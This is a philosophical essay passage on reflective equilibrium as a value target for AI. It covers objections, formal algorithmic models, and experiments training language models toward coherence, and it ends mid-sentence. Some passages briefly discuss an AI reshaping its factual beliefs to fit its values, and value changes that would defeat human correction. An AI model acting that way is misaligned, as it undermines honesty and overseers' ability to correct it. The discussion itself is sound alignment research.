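For centuries English law held that nobody should stand trial twice for the same crime. DNA testing made this rule harder to accept. The philosopher Manuel Cordes uses the example, as Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) report in *Reflective equilibrium*, to show that new factual beliefs can force a change in moral ones. Imagine a woman who believes in the rule and then hears about a man acquitted of murder. Years later, a new test finds his DNA on the victim's clothes, and she judges that he should be tried again. She has three main options:

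1. *Drop the judgment.* She keeps the rule and accepts that a probable murderer will go free. In its favour, a rule without exceptions stops prosecutors from putting someone they dislike on trial again and again.
2. *Amend the principle.* She allows a second trial when strong new evidence appears. She then tries the new version on other cases. It would let the state retry someone over a stolen bicycle, which seems excessive, so she limits it to serious crimes. It would also reward prosecutors who held evidence back at the first trial, so she requires evidence that they couldn't have produced then.
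3. *Suspend the case.* She keeps the rule for ordinary cases, marks this one as undecided, and tries to find out how often laboratories contaminate old samples.

Parliament took the second course for England and Wales in 2003. The method doesn't require her to do the same. Her choice depends on how sure she is of each belief and how many of her other beliefs would have to change with it.

She could also escape the conflict by deciding that DNA tests are unreliable. Cordes argues that a wish for coherence can justify changing a factual belief, but his example is determinism, and he assumes that the evidence doesn't favour either side. The evidence on DNA testing isn't balanced like that. A machine that freely changed its factual beliefs to resolve such conflicts would end up with whatever beliefs best suited its values.

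### Whether the method escapes the choice of starting point

A strict methodist who began with the rule about trials would have to drop the judgment, and a strict particularist who began with the judgment would have to amend the rule. The woman could do either. In 1988 DePaul described this freedom as one merit that people claim for reflective equilibrium. Rawls's critics, including Brandt and the philosopher Peter Singer, had complained that his starting points were too weak to support a moral theory. DePaul replied that they still assumed a theory must be built either from cases or from principles. Because they favoured principles, he said, they thought Rawls had chosen cases.

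The coherentist view is a fair description of how people think about hard cases, and it removes one arbitrary choice, but it still requires assuming something. DePaul conceded this in a footnote, accepting Chisholm's point that nobody can prove one of these positions without begging the question against the others. Coherentists differ in what they assume, so they beg the question against different opponents.

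Cling (1994), in *Posing the problem of the criterion*, agreed with the sceptic that we can't answer either of Chisholm's questions independently of the other, but held that we might answer both together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he gave no grounds for the claim he shares with the sceptic. Particularists and methodists both reject that claim, so on this objection he begged the question against them, much as the sceptic does.

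DePaul's coherentist takes no stand on whether either question has an independent answer. She starts with her beliefs about cases and criteria and sees where they lead. This is fairer to particularists and methodists, but it still begs the question against the sceptic, because someone who starts with beliefs about which acts are right already has an answer to that question. By 2009 Cling had given up coherentism for a sceptical position, and DePaul had accepted that every response to the problem begs the question.

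Earl Conee's 2004 version starts from how things seem, which can differ from what a person believes. In a familiar optical illusion, two lines seem unequal even to someone who has measured them and believes they are the same length. Similarly, an act can seem wrong to someone whose moral theory has convinced him that it is right. Starting from appearances doesn't require assuming that any of them are true, so Conee can leave open whether the process will end in scepticism.

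Beisbart and Brun would exclude an intuition that the person considers false. But Conee's broader starting point seems better suited to extrapolation, at least for people whose settled beliefs are worse than their hesitations. For example, equality still appeals to the far-right man, though he may have talked himself out of believing in it.

Conee's critics suspect that he has adopted a procedure, which would make him a methodist. Kevin McCain and William Rowley reply in *Pick Your Poison* (2014) that a driver who stays under 50 miles an hour complies with a 50-mile-an-hour speed limit even if she has never heard of it. In the same way, someone can use reflective equilibrium without believing that it is a good method. This reply requires that she can get good reasons from a method before she has any reason to trust it, and philosophers dispute whether that kind of circularity is acceptable.

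The coherentist defence suits a machine well, since a program can follow a rule without having any opinion of it. It doesn't help the programmers, who have to choose reflective equilibrium over the alternatives before they install it. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher was in the same position when he tested criteria by their usefulness and by how well everything fitted together. Robert Amico called this a coherentist form of methodism, because Rescher had assumed from the beginning that fitting together was the right test.

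### Poor starting judgments

Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium "seems to amount to no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". He argued that believing something firmly doesn't make it credible. Coherence doesn't obviously make it credible either, since a well-plotted novel is also coherent.

The charge of re-shuffling is the easier one to answer. Beisbart and Brun point out that, besides consistency, people in search of wide equilibrium want principles that are simple, cover many cases, and agree with what they know about the world. Any of these aims can force them to give up beliefs that were already consistent. The only limit is that the revised view must still be about the same subject. For example, a view on which promises have no force could hardly count as a theory of promises.

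Brandt's point about credibility is more serious, and Beisbart and Brun accept much of it. They agree that coherence can strengthen credibility but can't create it. For example, if three people with poor eyesight separately report the same number plate, they are probably right, though none of them would be convincing alone. But if none of them saw the car, their agreement is a coincidence. So Beisbart and Brun require some of the judgments in the final equilibrium to have credibility of their own, though not enough to justify them without the others.

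This makes their view a weak form of foundationalism, the theory that some beliefs have support that doesn't come from other beliefs. Their view is still a coherentist answer to the problem of the criterion, because the credible judgments can be about cases or principles, and all of them remain open to revision.

Beisbart and Brun leave the question of which judgments have this credibility to theories of memory, perception, intuition and so on. They think a normal person's sense of what is credible is reasonably accurate, and that everyone except a sceptic has to assume this. They also assume, without proving it, that coherence can raise weak credibility enough to justify a belief. These assumptions are much safer for judgments based on eyesight than for moral judgments. The witnesses are convincing because they didn't copy one another, but the Greeks who admired death in battle had learned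 to do so from the same poems and parents. A machine that found the same moral judgment in a million documents would have to work out how many of the writers had reached it independently.

DePaul had answered Brandt in his dissertation, *Intuitionism, Reliability and Reflective Equilibrium* (1983), by conceding that the method doesn't guarantee truth. He claimed only that no other method leads people to rational moral beliefs. In a later book, DePaul decided that making beliefs cohere wasn't enough. He thought people also need to ask how their lives, and the novels, films and plays they know, have shaped their capacity for moral judgment, and try to make sure it is neither naive nor corrupted. This is good advice and addresses Carlsmith's worry about the novel that turns its readers into egoists, but a programmer would need definitions of "naive" and "corrupted".

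### Judgments that evolution may have produced

Singer's objection is more specific than Brandt's. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but wouldn't push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Singer attributes the difference to evolution. For millions of years our ancestors could kill by pushing, so we evolved a strong emotional reaction to it, but nobody could kill by throwing a railway switch until recently. He thinks it doesn't matter morally how long a way of killing has been available, and concludes that reflective equilibrium gives such reactions too much weight.

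A coherentist can accept all this and treat Singer's explanation as a background theory that counts against the reaction to the footbridge case. Singer also relies on the judgment that the age of a method of killing doesn't matter morally. This is very plausible, but he didn't get it from biology.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate debunking arguments with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. Proponents of debunking arguments claim that natural selection shaped our values much as the pill shaped your belief, favouring values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were morally true. Some of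 these arguments are local and target a single group of values, such as retribution or the preference for one's own species, while global ones target morality as a whole.

Dale and Saad consider how debunking arguments could affect several kinds of value target, including the coherent extrapolation of people's preferences. The arguments could change the preferences that go into the extrapolation, because people who hear them may want different things. They could also change whose preferences count, if a bias towards our own kind turned out to be the only reason for excluding digital minds. And they could undermine the beliefs about fairness that made one procedure look better than another, or the limits the builders placed on the results.

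Dale and Saad show that debunking can undermine moral beliefs even if moral truth is whatever people would believe after ideal reflection. Suppose someone who accepts this theory thinks wasting food is always wrong. If fully informed reflection would lead people to discard that belief because of where it came from, then the belief is false by his own theory.

Local arguments are manageable because we can use our other values to correct the doubtful ones. The most sweeping global argument leaves no values to make that correction, and it also casts doubt on the judgment that extrapolation is a sensible response. Dale and Saad suggest that it may be reasonable to reject an argument that would overturn so much. Coherentists are well placed to do this because they can weigh the argument's premises against all the beliefs it would overturn. It is less clear that they should be so confident in rejecting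 it when the origin of those beliefs is what's in question.

Even if the arguments are bad, they pose a risk for a machine, because it might change its values after encountering one. An AI trained to discard prejudices with tribal origins might also discard the belief that friends and family matter. Dale and Saad think it is better for an AI to change its values too little in response to these arguments than too much. A wrong response could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, and a correct one wouldn't be enough to make an already dangerous AI safe. They want human overseers to be able to correct the AI's mistakes. They also suggest giving power to a group of AIs with very different outlooks and letting the group act only when most or all of its members agree.

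This advice is sound, but it conflicts with wide reflective equilibrium, in which every belief is open to revision and a good enough argument can cause a moral conversion. Rawls was describing a person reflecting in private, where a mistaken conversion usually does little harm. The builders of a powerful AI would have reason to slow the process down, or to separate what the AI concludes from what it is allowed to do.

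### Contented gamblers and coherent monsters

In 1980 the philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett described people who could be in equilibrium and still be plainly wrong. On a roulette wheel with 18 red pockets, 18 black and one green, the chance of black is 18 in 37 on every spin, whatever came before. Yet many gamblers feel that black is due after a run of reds. A gambler may accept the rule that a colour becomes more likely the longer it goes without coming up, along with all the bets that follow from it. His rule and his judgments then agree, so Goodman's account seems to justify the fallacy for him.

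Beisbart and Brun reply that the gambler has reached only a narrow equilibrium. In a wide equilibrium, his views would also have to fit probability theory, if he has good reason to accept it, and many people have corrected themselves this way. The reply works for roulette, where the gambler could also write down a few thousand spins and see that black does no better after a run of reds, but there is no comparable record of moral outcomes.

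A gambler who has never learned probability theory might keep his false beliefs about chance. Beisbart and Brun accept this because they think people can be justified in believing something false if it fits everything they have to go on. They also say that the method aims at understanding a subject through a theory, and that people may reasonably trade some accuracy for a principle they can apply. These points are sensible when applied to philosophers, but less reassuring to anyone choosing a value target for AI, because people would have to live with what the machine did even if its beliefs were reasonable given its evidence.

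Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised the same kind of objection in ethics in 2010. They imagined someone who judges that killing people at random is morally required. He could be calm, well informed, impartial and confident, so his judgment would pass all of Rawls's filters. If he adjusted his other beliefs to fit, he would have a coherent set of monstrous views.

Defenders have several answers to the worry about someone who starts from mistaken judgments. Beisbart and Brun observe that he may never reach an equilibrium, and that some of the judgments that survive the process need credibility of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares him to a scientist so committed to creationism that following scientific procedure doesn't help, though the procedure isn't at fault. It also cites the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who denies that we must call a person or his principles justified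 just because he has searched conscientiously for equilibrium. We can identify where he diverged from us and decide that he went wrong there.

Scanlon's answer seems the best of these, but it relies on our own judgments about random killing. Kelly and McGrath would prefer to admit only reasonable judgments. Most defenders of coherentism reject this restriction because nobody can say which judgments are reasonable without the theories that the process was supposed to assess. Accepting it would require a criterion before they started, which is the problem coherentism was meant to avoid. Builders can still refuse to start a machine from the murderer's views, as nearly everyone would want, but they would be relying on what they already believe. Decent people who start from different views may also reach different equilibria, which is a harder problem.

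### Whether a machine could follow it

Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium have answered each criticism by offering to include it among the background theories, which has exposed them to the further criticism that the method has too little content. Singer calls it "close to vacuous", and McPherson makes a similar criticism in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*. If one philosopher trusts intuitions about cases and another doesn't, telling them both to seek equilibrium won't settle their dispute. Scanlon concedes most of this, but replies that the method does rule out declaring a class of judgments justified in advance or excluding one from the start.

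A person can follow instructions this loose, but a programmer needs more precise ones. Brun and colleagues describe a minimal definition by Michael Schmidt with four conditions. The person starts from her current beliefs and the relevant theories, is prepared to revise any of them, considers them widely and as a whole, and identifies the most plausible system she can in the time available. The last condition uses the word "plausible", which is as hard to program as "wiser". Beisbart and Brun avoid calling reflective equilibrium a method because they don't want to suggest that it provides a recipe.

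The coherentist view's inputs are easier to obtain, since people can report their judgments and principles, and language models have already absorbed many of both. Its steps are harder to carry out, because wide equilibrium requires someone to consider every plausible principle and every argument about it, which Rawls doubted anyone could do. Beisbart and Brun treat it as an ideal that people can approach by changing a few beliefs at a time. A machine could get closer than any person, but it would still need a rule for when to stop, because a new argument can always upset the equilibrium.

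Goodman's word "unwilling" is easier to program than "plausible", because what someone is unwilling to give up is a fact about her psychology. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even the most elegant principle has no effect on a person's equilibrium unless she is won over to it. So if a machine deletes one of her judgments because it conflicts with a neat theory, the result is no longer her equilibrium. The machine would have to predict what she would give up after hearing the arguments, and her answer might depend on the order in which she heard them. In one study, the order and wording of moral problems influenced even professional philosophers, including those with expertise in the subject.

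Somebody therefore has to decide how firmly to hold each judgment, which conflicts to settle first, and how much weight to give a principle's simplicity. Beisbart and Brun say that philosophers have hardly begun to describe the process precisely, though a few, including these two, have written formal models that put numbers on some of these choices.

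## Reflective equilibrium written as an algorithm

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) quantifies most of these choices. It defines the whole process exactly enough for a computer to run, in response to the complaint that reflective equilibrium is only a collection of appealing metaphors.

### What goes into the program

The program works on a fixed list of sentences about one topic, called the sentence pool. Each sentence comes with its negation. Take the woman who believed that nobody should stand trial twice, and then heard about the man whose DNA was on a murder victim's clothes. A small pool for her might look like this:

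| Label | Sentence | Her starting view | What the rule implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Nobody should stand trial twice for the same crime | Accepts | Accept |
| Bicycle | The man acquitted of stealing a bicycle should not stand trial again | Accepts | Accept |
| Murder | The man acquitted of murder should stand trial again | Accepts | Reject |
| Fraud | The woman acquitted of fraud should not stand trial again | None | Accept |
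| Arson | The man acquitted of arson should not stand trial again | None | Accept |

The program also needs the inferential relations, a fixed list of valid arguments whose premises and conclusions come from the pool. There are four here, because the rule implies something about each case. Anyone who rejects an argument's conclusion must also reject at least one of its premises, so anyone who accepts Murder has to reject the rule.

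A person's commitments, C, are the sentences she accepts, and C₀ is the set she starts with. She may have no view on some sentences. She may also hold commitments that conflict, as this woman does, but she can't accept both a sentence and its negation.

A theory, T, is a consistent set of sentences from the pool. These sentences are its principles, and its content is everything that follows from them. Any sentence can be a principle, even a verdict on a single case. The rule by itself is one theory available to the woman. Another consists of just two verdicts, Bicycle and Murder, and its content also includes the negation of the rule.

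### How the program scores a view

Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is. Account, A(C, T), measures how well the theory fits the commitments. The program goes through the N sentences in the pool, not counting negations, and adds up penalties:

- 0 if the theory and the commitments agree, or if neither takes a view
- 0.3 if the theory takes a view and the person has none
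- 1 if the person has a commitment that the theory doesn't imply
- 1 if the theory and the commitments contradict each other

Then A = 1 − (total penalty ÷ N)². The rule contradicts Murder and goes beyond the woman's commitments on Fraud and Arson, so its penalty is 1.6 and its account is 1 − (1.6 ÷ 5)² = 0.898. The two verdicts contradict only the rule, so their penalty is 1 and their account is 1 − (1 ÷ 5)² = 0.96. Because the penalty is squared, a small misfit lowers A very little and each further one lowers it more.

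Systematicity, S(T), is higher for theories that derive a lot from a few principles. The formula is S = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) ÷ number of sentences in the content)², and a theory with no principles scores 0. The rule is a single principle, so it scores 1. The two verdicts are two principles with three sentences in their content, so they score 1 − (1 ÷ 3)² = 0.889.

Faithfulness, F(C | C₀), is 1 − (starting commitments dropped or denied ÷ N)². Adding new commitments does not affect the score, but giving up one of the woman's three starting commitments lowers it from 1 to 0.96. The measure protects whatever credibility the starting commitments have and keeps the person on the same subject.

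The overall score is Z = a·A + s·S + f·F, where the weights a, s and f are non-negative and add up to 1.

### Two alternating steps

The program improves the theory while holding the commitments fixed, then improves the commitments while holding the theory fixed, and repeats this until neither step changes anything:

```
C ← C₀
T ← any theory
repeat
    new T ← the theory with the highest a·A + s·S, given C
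    new C ← the commitments with the highest a·A + f·F, given new T
    if new T = T and new C = C, stop
    T ← new T
    C ← new C
```

If several options tie for the best score, the program keeps the current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random.

With each of the three sets of weights below, the best theory for the woman's starting commitments is either the rule or the two verdicts. The totals include a faithfulness of 1 because she hasn't given up any of those commitments yet.

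| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | Total for the rule | Total for the two verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.1 | 0.964 | 0.925 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.918 | 0.957 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.990 | 0.985 |

The top row uses the weights from Beisbart and colleagues' examples. With these weights, the program chooses the rule and then reconsiders the woman's commitments. Keeping Murder scores 0.35 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.436, and rejecting it scores 0.35 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.96 = 0.446, so she gives up her judgment that the murder suspect should stand trial again. She also adopts the rule's verdicts on fraud and arson, which carries no penalty. The next round changes nothing, and the program stops.

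When account has a weight of 0.8, the program selects the two verdicts instead. Rejecting the rule now scores 0.896 and keeping it scores 0.868, so she gives up the rule and keeps her judgment about the murder suspect. She still has no view on fraud or arson.

With a weight of 0.8 on faithfulness, the program chooses the rule, but giving up Murder would reduce faithfulness more than it would improve account, so she keeps all three starting commitments and adds the verdicts on fraud and arson. The program then stops, although she still believes both the rule and a judgment that contradicts it.

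Three programmers who agreed about every fact and argument could therefore leave her with three different views if they set the weights differently. The answer to Brandt's charge that reflective equilibrium only reshuffles prejudices also depends on the weights. As Beisbart and colleagues point out, how conservative the method is depends on the weight given to faithfulness.

### Why the program stops, and what it can miss

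The program always reaches a fixed point, meaning a state that both steps leave unchanged. Each step picks the best candidate, and the current option is always among the candidates, so the overall score can't fall. Since the program keeps the current option in a tie, any change must raise the score, and the program can never return to a state it has left. A finite pool allows only finitely many states, so the changes must eventually stop.

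The fixed point may still not be the best state available. The run that dropped the rule ended with a score of 0.985. At the same weights, a view that kept the rule, rejected Murder and adopted the verdicts on fraud and arson would have scored 0.996. The program can't reach that view because it would have to change the theory and the commitments at the same time. Switching to the rule while her commitments stayed the same would lower the score to 0.780.

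It took this path because the rule lost points at the start for its verdicts on two cases she hadn't considered. If she had already held those verdicts, the rule would have won under all three sets of weights. The outcome in this example therefore depended as much on which cases she had already considered as on what she believed.

Beisbart and colleagues call the best-scoring state a global optimum. They reserve "full" equilibrium for a global optimum in which the theory implies all the commitments and nothing else. The woman reaches full equilibrium with the first set of weights. With the second, her theory and commitments match perfectly, but another state scores higher. With the third, she reaches the global optimum, but it contains a contradiction.

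Their tests used seven sentences, two of which could serve as rival principles. In one case, a person started with five compatible commitments, some of which followed from one principle and some from the other. The program first adopted one principle together with a leftover commitment, then dropped the leftover to make the theory simpler. The rival principle would have done equally well, and the program chose between them at random.

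They then ran 500 random sets of starting commitments on the same seven sentences. About 95% of the end points were global optima, and three-quarters of those were full equilibria. When they varied the weights instead, the figures were 88% and 65%. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small network of arguments.

### What a larger test found

Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the model much more widely in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. They generated 50 random networks of arguments for each of four pool sizes, from six to nine sentences plus their negations, and combined each network with 20 random sets of starting commitments and 36 sets of weights.

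They also compared four variants of the model. Two used 1 − x in place of 1 − x², because they saw no stated reason for squaring the penalties. They also tried a search that takes less computation. The original program considers every possible theory or set of commitments at each step, whereas this search considers only those that differ from the current one in the person's attitude to a single sentence. There were 576,000 set-ups in all, and a few thousand runs took too long or branched too often to finish.

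| Variant | End points with consistent commitments | End points that were global optima | End points in full equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: squared, full search | 73% | 76% | 9% |
| Not squared, full search | 73% | 73% | 23% |
| Squared, one change at a time | 69% | 33% | 5% |
| Not squared, one change at a time | 82% | 45% | 20% |

These percentages count each distinct end point once per set-up. Counting every run separately makes little difference to the two full-search variants, but the last variant does much better, with 95% of its runs ending consistent and 48% in full equilibrium.

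The model is much less reliable here than in the earlier tests, and the results also vary a lot with the weights. In the original model, Freivogel and Cacean found that 98% of end points were global optima when systematicity had a weight of 0.7 and account only 0.1. At the weights that made the woman give up the rule, 31% of end points were global optima.

The results for consistency matter most for a value target, because a machine with contradictory aims might do almost anything. Consistent starting commitments nearly always stayed consistent, but when they were inconsistent, Freivogel and Cacean found that 54% of the original model's end points were also inconsistent. In the variants without squaring, the best-scoring states were always free of the contradiction if account had more weight than faithfulness, and never if it had less. Anyone using the model to build a value target should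 therefore give account more weight, though this also makes the program more likely to override what people believed at the start.

The low figures for full equilibrium are less clearly a fault. As Freivogel and Cacean say, it may not be desirable to force every set of beliefs into a perfectly neat theory. Someone who keeps a few moral judgments that no principle explains may be wiser than someone who gives them up for tidiness.

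All these networks were random, and nobody knows how closely they resemble the connections between real moral beliefs. They were also tiny. A philosopher's reconstruction of one famous article on the trolley problem needed 25 sentences. A person can accept each sentence, reject it or have no view, which makes 3²⁵, or roughly 850 billion, possible sets of commitments. According to Freivogel and Cacean, the original program would have to consider all of them every time it revised the commitments. Changing one sentence at a time avoids this and would be needed for large pools of sentences, but Freivogel and Cacean found that, on average, it reached global optima less often as the pool grew.

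### Coherence as constraint satisfaction

An older approach does not distinguish theories from commitments. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, start with a set of elements, which in ethics are principles and judgments, and link them in pairs. A positive constraint links two elements that support each other, and is satisfied if a person accepts both or rejects both. A negative constraint links two that conflict, and is satisfied if she accepts one and rejects the other. Each constraint has a weight, and the most coherent view is the division of elements into accepted and rejected that maximizes the total weight of satisfied constraints.

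For the woman's five sentences, positive constraints would link the rule to Bicycle, Fraud and Arson, and a negative one would link it to Murder. Accepting everything except Murder satisfies all four constraints, but so does accepting only Murder. In any network of this kind, swapping the accepted and rejected sets leaves every constraint as well satisfied as before, so coherence in this sense can't distinguish a moral outlook from its exact reverse. To break the tie, somebody has to favor certain elements from the start, much as faithfulness does in the newer model.

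Finding the most coherent division is also hard. There are 2ⁿ ways to divide n elements, so a network of 100 has about 1.27 × 10³⁰. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that no method can find the best division quickly for every network, assuming, as is widely believed, that P and NP are different. They show that any quick method would also quickly solve MAX CUT, the famously difficult problem of splitting a network in two so that the links between the halves have the greatest total weight.

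They describe five algorithms. One checks every division, which works only for very small networks, and another takes the elements in an arbitrary order, which they also consider of limited use. The other three are more practical:

- A neural network represents each element as a unit. Supporting units raise each other's activity and conflicting units lower it, until the network settles.
- A greedy algorithm repeatedly makes whichever choice looks best at that moment.
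- Semidefinite programming solves an easier version of the problem and converts the answer into a division. It guarantees that the result satisfies a high proportion of the constraints that could be satisfied.

A problem that is hard in general can still be solvable in particular cases. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) reports that a computer can find the exact answer for networks large enough to be useful. A network for a person's whole moral outlook would probably be much larger, so a machine would still have to approximate the answer.

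An approximation can score well on coherence and still be morally far from the best answer. The woman's scores of 0.985 and 0.996 were almost equal, but they belonged to views that disagreed about both the rule and the murder suspect. In *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, Wright criticises Thagard and Verbeurgt's account of human reasoning as conceptually confused. A similar worry applies in practice to AI, because if people agreed to let a machine act on their most coherent values and it used a shortcut that sometimes found different ones, it wouldn't be following the procedure they had agreed to.

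### A probabilistic version

Both of these models treat a person as accepting a sentence, rejecting it, or having no view, though most people are surer of some judgments than others. Dellsén's *Probabilifying Reflective Equilibrium* represents judgments as credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. It treats theories as things a person accepts, meaning that she uses them as premises when she reasons about the subject.

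Dellsén shows why we can't connect credence and acceptance by simply accepting whatever is probable enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.75, and someone gives two independent claims a credence of 0.8 each. She would accept both, but the chance that both are true is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so she wouldn't accept that they are both true. It is hard to see how anyone could reason from two premises separately but not together.

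Dellsén solves this by having the person compare comprehensive theories, each of which answers every question she has about the subject. In equilibrium, her credences obey the laws of probability, and everything she accepts follows from the comprehensive theory she considers most probable. Her accepted views are therefore consistent, and she is prepared to accept whatever they imply.

This allows her to accept claims that she thinks are probably false. Suppose the woman gives a credence of 0.4 to a complete view of criminal justice that allows a second trial of the murder suspect, and 0.35 and 0.25 to two views that forbid it. She accepts the first view, and therefore the second trial, even though she thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the view is wrong. Dellsén considers this a strength, because philosophers accept an implausible verdict when it comes with the best overall theory. This is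 reasonable when the aim is to understand a subject, but it is a poor rule for a machine that has to decide whether to put someone on trial.

A stricter version of the model would help by requiring the most probable view to be much more probable than any rival that denies the claim. Since 0.4 isn't much more than 0.35, the woman would suspend judgment. A machine could also act on the credences directly and weigh how bad each mistake would be. Its value target would then depend on the credences, and the accepted theory would only help to explain them.

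Dellsén describes only the final state and doesn't say how a person should get there. Even the woman's five sentences allow 17 complete and consistent views, one with the rule and 16 without it. The number grows very quickly as the pool gets larger.

### What people still have to supply

The three models meet the four requirements for a runnable procedure to different degrees.

| | Beisbart and colleagues | Thagard and Verbeurgt | Dellsén |
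|---|---|---|---|
| Obtainable inputs | Yes, for a small topic | Yes, for a small topic | Doubtful, because every complete view needs a probability |
| Computable, affordable steps | Yes for small pools; larger ones need shortcuts | Exact answers for some networks, approximations for others | No steps given |
| Stopping rule | Neither step changes anything | The chosen algorithm finishes or settles | None |
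| No undefined value word | Yes | Yes | Yes, given the credences |

The model by Beisbart and colleagues can therefore be run on a small scale, which answers the complaint that nobody could program reflective equilibrium. It uses a formula in place of "plausible", the word that made Schmidt's minimal definition unusable. The program never interprets the sentences in the pool, even though they contain words like "should". It would produce the same result if the sentences were about gardening, provided the arguments had the same pattern. A machine acting on the result would also need a way to interpret the sentences.

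Someone also has to supply four things before the program can start:

- *The sentence pool.* The woman's pool doesn't contain Parliament's exception for new evidence, so the program can't find it. Suppose somebody adds a rule with this exception, and the murder case is the only one with new evidence. With the first set of weights, the old rule and the new one then tie for the best score, and the program chooses between them at random.
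- *The inferential relations.* A lawyer might say that the first murder trial didn't count because someone had bribed the jury. The rule would then no longer forbid another trial, and the conflict would disappear. Beisbart and colleagues suggest building background theories into the arguments in this way, which brings the model closer to wide equilibrium but requires somebody to settle those theories in advance.
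- *The weights.* Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether reflective equilibrium itself requires particular weights, whether they should depend on the topic, or whether each person may choose her own.
- *The starting commitments.* The model counts them all equally, though its designers say that it could give firmer ones more weight. If faithfulness had no weight at all, the starting commitments wouldn't matter to the best possible score. Any consistent one-sentence theory would then get a perfect score once the person accepted everything it implied, even if the sentence recommended killing people at random.

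The last case also shows that the measure of systematicity is crude. A theory with one principle always scores 1, whether it covers every trial or a single stolen bicycle. Freivogel and Cacean considered several replacements, but none had all six features they wanted.

A language model could draft the pool and the arguments, and could guess a person's commitments from her writing. Choosing the weights is harder, because people don't usually have opinions about them. A programmer could try to infer them from how the person has changed her mind. But someone who has always clung to her prejudices would then get a high weight for faithfulness, so the program would preserve those prejudices.

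## Experiments that train language models towards coherence

A language model might supply much of this without anyone writing it out. It has learned moral judgments, principles and arguments from text, and its answers reflect how people usually weigh competing considerations. But the people who wrote the text disagreed, so a model's answers often conflict. Since 2022, researchers have studied the effects of training models to give answers that are consistent with one another.

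### Retraining a model on its own arguments

Delphi, the model that learned moral verdicts from crowdworkers, judged it wrong to hurt a cat so that a dog could survive and wrong to hurt the dog to save the cat, but equally wrong to let both die. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, cite this example and suggest that models may contradict themselves because they combine people's opinions one sentence at a time. The combination can be inconsistent even if every person is consistent. Suppose three people disagree about the man acquitted of murder:

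| | Nobody should stand trial twice | His first trial counted | He should stand trial again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No, because someone bribed the jury | Yes |
| Clara | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nobody could consistently hold all three majority opinions. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma, and a model that learned only how often people assert each sentence would run into it.

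To test the idea, Betz and Richardson simulated 120 small societies. Each had 5, 15 or 25 authors with consistent views about how to rank items, which one can think of as tennis players ranked by height. Each society's authors wrote about 100,000 short texts in an artificial language, in which they could say only that one player was taller or shorter than another. The researchers then trained a separate small language model on each society's texts. To measure a model's degree of belief in a sentence, they hid the word for "taller" or "shorter" and recorded the probability the model assigned to each word.

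When most authors had stated a view, these probabilities closely matched the share who held it. Many of the models also contradicted themselves. The worst failed about one in five checks of rules such as "if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C".

Betz and Richardson then retrained each model for 600 rounds on its own writing. Each round had three steps:

1. The model started from 200 sentences that it found probable and continued them into longer texts.
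2. The program kept well-formed sentences from the highest-scoring texts and hid the word for "taller" or "shorter" in each one.
3. The model trained on filling in the hidden words.

The models had learned to write in the form of arguments. After stating that A is taller than B and B is taller than C, a model would often conclude that A is taller than C, even if it gave that sentence a low probability on its own. Training on the conclusion then raised its probability. In societies of 15 authors who disagreed widely and left some of their views unstated, the share of checks that failed fell from roughly 15% to less than 4%. Further training on the authors' texts had no comparable effect. The changes also became smaller over time, so the models seemed to settle.

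Betz and Richardson regard this as a kind of reflective equilibrium. The comparison is reasonable, because each round works out what a few beliefs imply and adjusts others to fit, and nobody had to choose any weights. But the players had no real heights, so the experiment couldn't test whether the final rankings were more accurate than the first ones. A follow-up, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023), found that similar retraining brought models' degrees of belief into line with the laws of probability. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, since later researchers have used far larger models and ordinary English.

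### Searching for labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, started with pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. Their method, internal coherence maximization, takes a list of claims and searches for a set of true and false labels that fit together. It gives each set of labels, D, the score

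U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P stands for mutual predictability. To calculate it, the program hides one label at a time, finds the probability the model assigns to that label given all the others, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. I is the number of contradictions, and α is the weight given to predictability relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues began with α = 50.

They illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty; honesty is more harmless than lying; cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code; and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. The probabilities below are invented to show how the formula works.

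| Labels for the four claims, in order | Probability of each label, given the others | P | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.6 | −2.04 | 0 | −102 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.3 | −4.82 | 0 | −241 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

The third set scores badly because its labels favour honesty in one pair and cheating in the other, which makes them hard to predict from one another. The last set contradicts itself (I is 4 because the formula counts each contradictory pair twice), but it still scores best because a model may confidently predict another "true" after three "true" labels. Wen and colleagues found that the penalty alone left many contradictions, so their program also repairs them directly.

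The first two sets are exact opposites. Thagard and Verbeurgt's networks always gave a moral outlook and its reverse the same score, so somebody had to break the tie. Here the pretrained model breaks it, because it has learned what "harmless" means from people's writing.

With thousands of claims, the program can't check every possible set of labels, so it approximates:

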